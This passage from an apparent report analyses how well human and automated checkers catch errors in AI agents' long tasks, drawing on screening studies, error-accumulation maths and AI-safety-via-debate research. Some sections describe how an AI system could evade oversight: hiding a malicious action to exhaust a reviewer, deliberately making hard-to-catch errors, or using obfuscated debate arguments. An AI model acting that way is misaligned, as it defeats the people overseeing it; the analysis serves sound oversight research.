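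Using two screeners also produced more false alarms, which here are irrelevant abstracts that someone then has to read in full. One screener wrongly included 20.8% of the irrelevant abstracts, and two wrongly included 31.3%. At these rates, a second checker in Project A would raise the number of bad steps caught from about 35 of the 40 to about 39, but would also raise the number of good steps rejected from about 410 to 610, or roughly 50 extra false alarms for each extra bad step caught.

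In *The value of a second reviewer for study selection in systematic reviews*, Stoll, Izadi and colleagues (2019) report that a second reviewer found an additional 6.6% to 9.1% of eligible studies at the abstract stage, even though the reviewers were highly experienced. The benefit varies widely, though. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier survey of the evidence in which single screeners missed between 0 and 58% of studies, with a median of 5%.

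Missing a few studies may not change a review's conclusions. The same paper describes one analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which the conclusions stayed the same. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using one screener takes about 60% less time than using two. Some teams therefore accept the risk of missing studies when they need a quick answer.

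### Double reading of mammograms

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of English records on 805,206 women to assess what the second of the two mammogram readers contributed. Of the 7,055 cancers found by screening, 627 (8.9%) were found only because of the second reader.

The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for more tests. Recalling everyone whom either reader was worried about would have raised this to 6.19%, or about 11,600 more women. When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a small group decided, a step called arbitration, which reduced recalls to 4.08%. Using two readers with arbitration found more cancers than the first readers alone and recalled fewer women.

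It took about 1,280 second readings to find each extra cancer. These cancers were smaller and less aggressive on average than the others. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. A second code reviewer could also find mostly minor faults, and counting the extra catches would not show this.

The comparison is also hypothetical, because every first reader knew that a colleague would look at the same images. A reader with sole responsibility might have been more careful, and the second reader's real contribution would then be smaller.

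Without arbitration, a second checker adds false alarms as well as catches. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. About one in five of the first readers' recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of the additional recalls.

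### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse separately compares the medicine with the doctor's order. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second details such as the name of the drug or the calculated dose, and the second nurse may then just confirm them.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed two-hour simulations with planted errors. The nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when one person checked and 77.7% when two people checked independently. If both nurses had worked as carefully as they did alone and missed errors independently of each other, pairs would have caught about 89%, so the actual gain was about half of what this calculation predicts.

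Only experienced nurses benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, which could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, meaning that people try less hard when they share a task. The split by experience was a secondary analysis, so another trial should confirm it before a hospital relies on it.

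Each independent double check added about five minutes per set of medicines, and few nurses seem to do them on real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and these did not significantly reduce medication errors. The comparison was not randomized, but it gives little reason to think that a second signature alone helps much.

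*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports nurses' explanations for why the second check becomes a formality. Some said they lacked the time and staff, or that rechecking a familiar medicine was unnecessary. One said of a dose that had not changed in three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today".

### Why second checkers miss things

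Even a conscientious second checker may have a harder job than the first. Colin Drury, who proposed the two-step model of inspection, studied this with colleagues in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986). When factories inspect the same goods repeatedly, inspectors detect a smaller share of the remaining defects at each stage, because earlier inspectors have already removed some defects.

In Project A, the first checker accepts 1,948 steps, 8 of which are bad. If a second checker sees only the accepted steps, 0.4% of them are bad instead of 2%, and the second checker will probably apply a stricter criterion for calling a step bad. The 8 bad steps are also likely to be harder to spot than the ones the first checker caught. If both people checked all 2,000 steps separately, the prevalence would stay at 2% for each of them, and the second checker would have 52 more steps to check.

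Drury's team then used a mathematical model to compare ways of combining two inspectors. Two were better than one, as expected, but the way they were combined changed overall performance by only 5% to 10%. Having good inspectors mattered more. However, the model treats inspectors as signal detectors, so it does not account for people slacking off because a colleague is also checking.

A second checker may also defer to the first. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records on 1.1 million women to compare second readers in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader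 did about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision.

Second readers therefore seem to have copied some of their colleagues' recalls but not their misses. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ between readings with the first decision hidden and those with it shown. Most screening centers always hid or always showed the first decision, so other differences between centers may have affected the comparison. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study, from a program without arbitration, in which screening detected 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first decision and 76% when they could.

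The first reader's seniority seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that Scottish second readers agreed more with first readers more experienced than themselves. Pairs who agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, though the study had only 11 readers. Code review tools usually show who has already approved a change. Hiding earlier approvals until the second reviewer has decided would take almost no effort.

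### Planted threats at airports

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener decides whether the bag needs a search, as with any other bag. A screener who catches the planted threat learns immediately that it was not real, and the system records every catch and miss.

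This gives each screener a detection rate. Buser analyzed four years of data from one airport, with 1.2 million planted images and 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more planted images were more likely to catch the real items. On average, they caught 79.5% of the real items, a far higher rate than in the undercover test described earlier.

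The screeners did better on the planted images than in the covert tests. An earlier study that Buser cites found that a third of planted images look unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes notice the editing instead of the weapon.

A dependable score also requires many planted errors. Buser found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to separate stronger screeners roughly from weaker ones but not for decisions such as compulsory retraining. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them. At that rate, Project A would contain only about 60 planted errors.

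These data can't show whether planted threats make people better at catching real ones, because there was no comparison group without planted threats. Detection of the planted images rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognize the images. Buser suggests replacing some of them regularly, for example 10% a year.

### Planted targets and bursts in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have compared searches with and without planted targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these in one burst, with a T in half of them, while others saw them scattered among the original displays, with a T in every one. Both methods improved detection in the original displays without measurably increasing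 false alarms.

In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at objects that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, but did not examine more of each display. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two kinds, and detection of the other did not improve.

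Planted errors have a serious limitation in code review, because a company can only plant the kinds of fault it has already thought of. Planting missing permission checks may help people notice other missing permission checks, but it probably won't help them notice a delivery charge in the wrong currency unit.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested bursts in 2007 with simulated luggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment. People searched 1,000 images, of which 2% contained a target, without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search. Half of the burst images contained a target, and people learned whether they had been right. The benefit carried over to the main search, where people missed no larger a share of the targets than in the bursts. Wolfe's group tried seven manipulations, including having two people search together,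 and only the bursts improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

False alarms also rose in the 2007 experiment, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly loosened people's criterion. In two follow-up studies, one of cervical-smear screeners and one of airport screeners, d′ improved as well. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, so the bursts have to be repeated. Wolfe's group added 400 images to a workload of 1,000.

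Chen and Howe asked whether that effort would be better spent on a second checker. In one arrangement, two people searched every display and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each display, and the time saved went into displays with planted targets and feedback. The planted targets raised the share of displays containing a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 70 planted targets for every 100 real displays.

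When people searched blurry disks that imitated tumors, those in the planted-target arrangement probably caught more targets, but they raised almost three times as many false alarms and were no better at telling targets from harmless disks. With letters, which are easier to tell apart, the results were ambiguous. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest advantage for either arrangement could have gone unnoticed. Still, Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

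### Limits on slides, shifts and pace

US rules allow a person to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides for signs of cancer in an eight-hour period, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. The hourly limit is 12.5 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes. Screeners may handle more when a computer has already selected the areas to look at. Laboratories should also set a personal maximum for each screener by comparing their accuracy with their speed.

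Direct evidence for a daily limit of 100 slides is hard to find. A good test would have screeners read slides with known answers at different daily workloads. One limit is unlikely to suit everyone, because screeners differ so much in accuracy. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that individual detection rates in one laboratory ranged from 64% to 100%. A slow but inaccurate screener could stay well under the limit and still miss a third of the abnormal slides.

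European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit that Buser suspects came from laboratory studies of vigilance. In Buser's controlled experiment, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Breaks had no effect on detection, and screeners who worked without them did not get worse over the hour. They did report more distress, which could matter over months of work.

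Buser also ran the four-month airport study in which screeners could work for up to an hour but chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average. They lost accuracy only at a fast pace. Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in whether they caught a planted threat, while time on task, pace and the other measured conditions together explained less than 2%. Choosing good checkers may therefore help more than shortening shifts, as Porter and colleagues' results at Lucent also suggested. In the English trial, reversing the order in which the second reader saw the mammograms, so that two tired people never read the same ones, did not help either.

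These results support limiting pace more than limiting hours. In an earlier airport study that Buser describes, the detection rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute (one every 11 seconds). People approving an agent's commands can easily exceed that pace.

### Evidence from AI work

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who check an AI system's work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands allows a rough estimate for using a machine as the second checker. The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

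The closest evidence on planted errors comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants improved after receiving feedback, though the study had no comparison group without feedback. The closest evidence on workload limits comes from Yan's experiment, in which fewer prompts did not make people more critical.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Cost | Tested on AI work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
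| Second person screening abstracts | Detection rate up from 86.6% to 97.5% | False alarm rate up from 20.8% to 31.3% | No |
| Second mammogram reader, with arbitration | About 10% more cancers found | A second reading for every woman, plus arbitration | No |
| Independent second check by a nurse | Detection rate up from 66.3% to 77.7%, with no gain for early-career nurses | About 5 minutes per set of medicines | No |
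| Primed second check by a nurse | No significant reduction in errors | The second nurse's time | No |
| Automatic classifier added to a person | Detection rate up from 13.6% to 89.6% | Any harmless commands it blocks | Yes |
| Scattered planted targets with feedback | Detection rate up from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment | 50 extra displays for every 150 | Feedback only, without a control group |
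| Bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Rare targets missed no more often than common ones | 400 extra images per 1,000, and more false alarms | No |
| Limit of 100 slides a day | Unknown | Fewer slides per screener | No |
| Ten-minute break every 20 minutes | None over one hour, but less distress | A third of working time | No |
| Fewer approval prompts | None | Some actions go ahead unseen | Yes, in one small experiment |

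## How missed errors add up over thousands of steps

A checker who catches nine errors in ten will probably still miss at least one in a project of 2,000 steps. This estimate comes from a short calculation, which assumes that errors are random, that every check is equally good and that every miss does harm.

### The basic calculation

Let N be the number of steps, e the share of steps that the agent gets wrong, and d the checker's detection rate. On average the agent makes N × e errors, and the checker misses a share 1 − d of them:

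expected undetected errors = N × e × (1 − d)

A step leaves an undetected error only if the agent gets it wrong and the checker misses it, which has a probability of e × (1 − d). If the steps don't influence one another, the chances of avoiding this multiply:

chance of no undetected errors = (1 − e × (1 − d))^N

The table assumes 2,000 steps and a 1% error rate, half the rate in Project A, so the agent makes 20 errors on average. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused.

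| Detection rate | Undetected errors, on average | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 1 in 540 million |
| 13.6% | 17.3 | 1 in 34 million |
| 70% | 6 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.74% | 0.05 | 95% |

Pairs of people sorting abstracts had one of the best detection rates in the trials of second checkers, at 97.5%. At that rate, half an error would remain on average, with a 61% chance that none would remain.

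A more accurate agent helps too. With an error rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 97.4% would be enough for a 95% chance of a project with no remaining errors. People would probably catch a smaller share of these rarer errors, but fewer errors could still remain overall. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 70% as the agent improved, 0.6 errors would remain instead of 2.

Cutting the same work into smaller pieces raises N and lowers e in proportion, so it helps only if people judge the pieces better.

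The expected number of undetected errors is the same whether or not the steps are independent, but the chance of having none can be very different. Suppose the 20 errors come from two wrong assumptions, each spoiling ten steps, and the checker has a 90% chance of noticing each assumption and fixing all ten of its steps. Two errors still remain on average, but the project now has no errors 81% of the time, ten 18% of the time and all twenty 1% of the time.

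Agents' errors often spread like this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude annotated 95 failed runs and marked 74 in which the agent kept and reused a wrong belief or other faulty state. The table therefore probably understates the chances of a clean project, but the bad outcomes are also worse than the averages suggest.

### Rejected steps

A checker with a 5% false alarm rate would also reject 99 of the 1,980 good steps. If it detected 90% of the bad steps, it would reject 18 of them, so only about 15% of its rejections would be correct.

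Someone then has to redo the 117 rejected steps, and the new versions can also contain errors. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, this adds only about 0.1 undetected errors. But an agent that failed a step once may well fail it again. If each new attempt at the 18 bad steps has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the errors each time, the number of undetected errors rises from 2 to about 3.6. Repeated rejections can eventually let an error in a hard step through, because the checker may miss it on any new attempt.

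### Two checkers with the same blind spots

If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both, or 1.8 of the 20. If they tend to miss the same errors, more will remain.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear plants has a method for dealing with such dependence. It was written for operators who fail one task after another, but the same arithmetic works for checkers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the handbook's five equations into one:

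chance that the second checker misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the second checker's usual miss rate and a is the degree of dependence, from 0% for unrelated misses to 100% for identical ones. For two checkers with a k of 30%, the handbook's five levels give these results:

| Dependence | a | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed | Undetected errors | Chance of none |
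| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0% | 30% | 1.8 | 16.5% |
| Low | 5% | 33.5% | 2.0 | 13.4% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 40% | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| High | 50% | 65% | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 0.25% |

Under high dependence, the second checker prevents half as many misses as under no dependence. Engineers have used these levels for over forty years, although the values of a had no documented basis and the handbook recommended revising them.

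Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure a, using student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. These estimates are very rough because each rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students. They are also likely to be high because every pair shown had at least one joint failure. Yang and Park also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail an action only once in 1,000 tries. If the actions were hard for students regardless of earlier mistakes, much of the apparent dependence would disappear.

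The trials of second checkers give somewhat better estimates of a. By the same formula, a is about 6% for the people who sorted abstracts and about 49% for the nurses who checked medicines, close to the handbook's low and high levels. The nurses' figure includes any effect of nurses trying less hard because a colleague was also checking.

Anthropic's experiment allows a similar estimate for a person and a machine. The automatic classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If the misses were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimate of a is 62%, above the handbook's high level. The commands that the classifier missed may have looked less dangerous to the testers too.

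This dependence made little practical difference because the testers caught so few commands. Both checks missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been unrelated. If the testers had caught 90% of the commands overall, the same degree of dependence would have mattered much more, because they would have missed about 66% of what got past the classifier instead of the 10% expected if the misses were unrelated.

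### A checker who tires

The basic model also gives the checker the same detection rate at step 2,000 as at step 1. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. An automatic guard scores each of an agent's actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person's detection rate after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the person's capacity. The reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the rate reaches 20%.

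Turan ran this on 125 actions that he had labeled himself, 83 of which he considered too risky to run without approval. The best threshold was between a strict one, which tires the person out, and a lenient one, which lets the guard approve risky actions that the person never sees.

| Capacity C | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Risky actions let through at the best setting | Risky actions let through when the person reviews everything |
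| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse than reviewing only some actions, but this result depends on the guard having some information about how risky each action is. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the bad actions, so an extra review can do harm only by tiring the reviewer before a more dangerous action arrives.

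If the errors in the 2,000-step project were scattered at random and nothing indicated where they were, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 4.4 of the 20 by checking everything and only about 1 by stopping after 300 steps. (The model doesn't let the reviewer recover, so a night's sleep makes no difference.)

Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. The reviewer has a capacity of 25. When the guard sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. When the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the reviewer is exhausted under either policy, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time.

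Turan says these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to data from real people. The curve is plausible for quick permission prompts, where Anthropic's testers went from refusing 17% of dangerous commands to 5% as sessions got longer. It is a poor fit for the English mammography readers, whose detection rate did not clearly decline over 200 cases. The reviewers in his model also start out perfect, and about two thirds of the actions they check are risky, far more than in ordinary work.

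### Few careful checks or many quick ones

A company could also have people check only some of the steps. If they check a random share f, the expected number of undetected errors is N × e × (1 − f × d). Suppose people can either check 300 random steps carefully, with a detection rate of 90%, or glance at all 2,000, with a detection rate of 13.6%. The 300 steps contain 3 errors on average, of which people catch 2.7. Glancing at all 2,000 steps catches 13.6% of 20 errors, which is also about 2.7. Both methods leave about 17 errors undetected.

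There are 6.7 times as many quick checks as careful ones, so the careful checks save time only if each takes less than 6.7 times as long. If a quick check takes 8 seconds, as in Yan's experiment, the limit for a careful one is about 53 seconds. Reading a thirty-line function properly takes longer than that, so the quick checks would take less time in total.

I still think the careful checks are more useful in most projects. They can find faults that nobody would notice at a glance, such as silent defects. They also help measure the quality of the agent's work. A checker who is known to detect 90% of errors and finds three in 300 steps can estimate that the whole project has about 22. This estimate is loose, because even if the checker found none, the upper 95% limit for the project would be 22 errors.

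Careful checks catch many more errors if people can direct them at the riskiest steps. If the 300 riskiest steps contained half of the errors, the checker would catch 9 instead of 2.7. If they contained all of the errors, the checker would catch 18, as many as someone who checked all 2,000 steps with the same care. But people need a good way to rank steps by risk, and if the ranking overlooks a kind of error, the steps with that error go unchecked.

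### Later tests and harmless errors

Some errors that a checker misses come to light later, when a test fails or a user complains. Others never matter, such as a bug in a function that nobody uses. If t is the share of missed errors that something catches in time, and h is the share of the rest that do harm, then

expected harmful errors = N × e × (1 − d) × (1 − t) × h

With a detection rate of 70%, an average of six errors get past the checker, and the chance that none do is 0.25%. If later tests catch half of the missed errors and a third of the rest do harm, an average of one harmful error remains, and the chance that none remain is 37%. With a detection rate of 90%, that chance would be 72%. A mediocre checker can therefore be good enough for a project with thorough tests and modest stakes.

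But t may be small for the errors that people miss, especially silent defects. A later checker who works from the same mistaken plan as the first may also miss the same errors, and then the dependence formula applies again.

Wang and colleagues studied failed runs and found that agents often missed later chances to correct an error. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully undid the damage. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

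These figures can't be used as estimates of t, because the study included only failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed an error and repaired it would mostly have succeeded and so been excluded.

In the longer of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used, with 88 annotated runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run. In a 2,000-step project, that would be around step 360, and the agent could build 1,640 more steps on the mistake before anyone found it. If one of those steps sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, finding the error afterwards may not undo the harm.

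In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research fields correct their mistakes less reliably when their hypotheses are hard to test. In physics, by contrast, experiments and a new theory forced researchers to give up the luminiferous ether, a medium that light was supposed to travel through. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may get no second chance with an assessment that wrongly calls a powerful AI system safe, because deploying the system could do the harm that reveals the mistake.

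### Errors that avoid the checker

An average detection rate has been enough so far because random errors are a mixture of easy and hard ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the function. Suppose people catch half of the 20 errors 75% of the time and the other half 8% of the time. The average detection rate is 41.5%, and on average 11.7 errors remain, 9.2 of them hard ones.

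A system deliberately trying to get errors past a reviewer would make only the kind that is hard to catch. On average, 18.4 of the 20 errors would then remain, and each error would have a 92% chance of getting through instead of 58.5%. The system could also wait until the reviewer had approved fifty harmless commands in a row. If people never catch a certain kind of error, a system that had identified it could get every such error through, however high the average detection rate.

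The chance of catching sabotage also depends on how many errors it requires. If a system has to plant 20 errors, a checker who catches 8% of errors has an 81% chance of catching at least one. That could be enough to stop the sabotage, but only if people recognize the error as deliberate instead of sending it back as an ordinary bug. If the system needs only one error to do the damage, the checker has an 8% chance of catching it.

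Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes an AI system's errors drift towards ones that are hard to catch. This can happen even if the system has no goals, because training makes it less likely to repeat mistakes that reviewers catch and rewards mistakes that they miss.

For example, suppose training removes 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. There are now 10 errors instead of 20, and 8.5 get through instead of 11.7. The product has improved and the reviewer is as good as before, but the detection rate has fallen from 41.5% to about 15%. A company that kept using the old rate would estimate that 5.9 errors had got through, which is almost a third too low.

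Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper gives arguments and examples but no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much harder these mistakes are to catch than human errors.

### Voting among several agents

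In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the proposal to split large tasks into smaller questions, described how errors add up in systems built from many AI agents. If ten agents contribute to a decision and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. His remedy, reliability amplification, uses several agents for each decision. Three agents discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

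If three agents vote on each decision and two good ones can always outvote a bad one, the decision goes wrong only when at least two are bad. If each agent fails at rate ε, the probability of this is about 3ε². When ε is 1%, that is 0.03%, so 2,000 decisions would contain 0.6 errors on average instead of 20. The chance of no errors would be 55% before any person checked the work.

Majority voting works only under the fairly strong assumptions that failures are rare on every question and unrelated between agents. On a question that each agent gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The same is true of human checkers who reject a step only by majority. If each has an 8% chance of catching a fault, a majority of three catches it less than 2% of the time. Letting any one of them reject the step would catch it 22% of the time, though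 with more false alarms.

Good agents also have to recognize one another's good proposals. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents choose at random and those with good answers can't agree, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a much smarter bad agent could talk the others into a harmful choice. In a long project, they also need a shared plan, or the two who lost a vote may be unable to take over if the winner fails later.

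Voting has worked on a very long task that suits it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, AI agents voted on each move of a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. They solved it without errors even with a simple rule that the first answer to get three votes won. If each vote had a 1% chance of being wrong, this rule would leave up to about ten wrong moves in a million. At 0.1%, it would leave about 0.01, so the individual votes had to be quite reliable already. A few moves took notably more votes than others, which suggests that some were harder for every voter.

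Each move in that puzzle has one right answer, so correct votes match exactly, but most steps in a software project have many acceptable versions. Copies of one model may also share the same misunderstanding, in which case taking more votes helps little.

### Judging only the disputed step

Another proposal greatly reduces the number of steps a person has to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest that two AI systems argue about an answer while a person decides who wins. In their example of a long calculation, one system, Alice, reports the final result and the result at the halfway point, and the other, Bob, says which half is wrong. Alice then reports the result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the person checks. Narrowing 2,000 steps to one takes 11 rounds.

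If the person judges that step correctly 90% of the time, the verdict on the whole calculation is also right 90% of the time. Fixing a project with 20 separate errors would take about 20 such disputes, and a judge who got 90% of them right would still leave 2 errors, as in the basic model. But a person can take far more care over 20 judgments than over 2,000, and could spend an hour on each and finish within three working days.

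*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formalizes this saving as the fewest bits of the debate that a judge has to inspect, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex tasks.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a pull request might go. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system defends the function by tracing through it, and the critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The reviewer then only has to look up which version is installed and doesn't need to understand the rest of the pull request.

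All of this depends on the critic finding the error and pointing it out. Irving and colleagues state the central assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as something to test, and it can fail. In obfuscated arguments, a dishonest system splits an easy question into pieces so hard that its opponent can't find the flawed one, even if both know there is a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this happened in earlier experiments.

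Their own protocol changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If it can't, the estimator wins, so an argument fails if it is too obscure for either system to judge.

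The protocol can also reject sound arguments. It accepts a correct argument only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't change the conclusion. A chain of 2,000 steps that must all be right seems very unstable. If each step is 99.9% certain, the chance that all are right is 13.5%. At 99.99%, it is 82%. An agent would probably need to support its work with overlapping evidence, such as tests that cover several steps at once.

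The person also has to judge the disputed step correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a low average error rate among judges is not enough. Even if people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, systems trained to win debates might learn to steer towards the other 1%.

The post suggests letting the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that the critic's opponent wins only if its argument still holds when some answers are wrong. But someone has to choose which set of questions to measure that share against, and the questions that trained systems ask may be very different from the ones people normally answer.

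Experiments with human judges have found limited gains in accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when a single system argued for one answer. Combining several judges' votes with weights raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

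Debaters can also exploit judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined judges' written explanations of 196 decisions in debates where one side used a biased argument. The judges had sided with the biased debater in 62% of these decisions. They seemed more accurate when they relied on physical evidence.

The judges in both experiments had to weigh whole arguments, which is harder than looking up a software library's version. If systems can usually narrow their disputes to facts that simple, people may judge correctly far more often than 57.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of 100 words, so their results don't show how far a longer debate could narrow a dispute.
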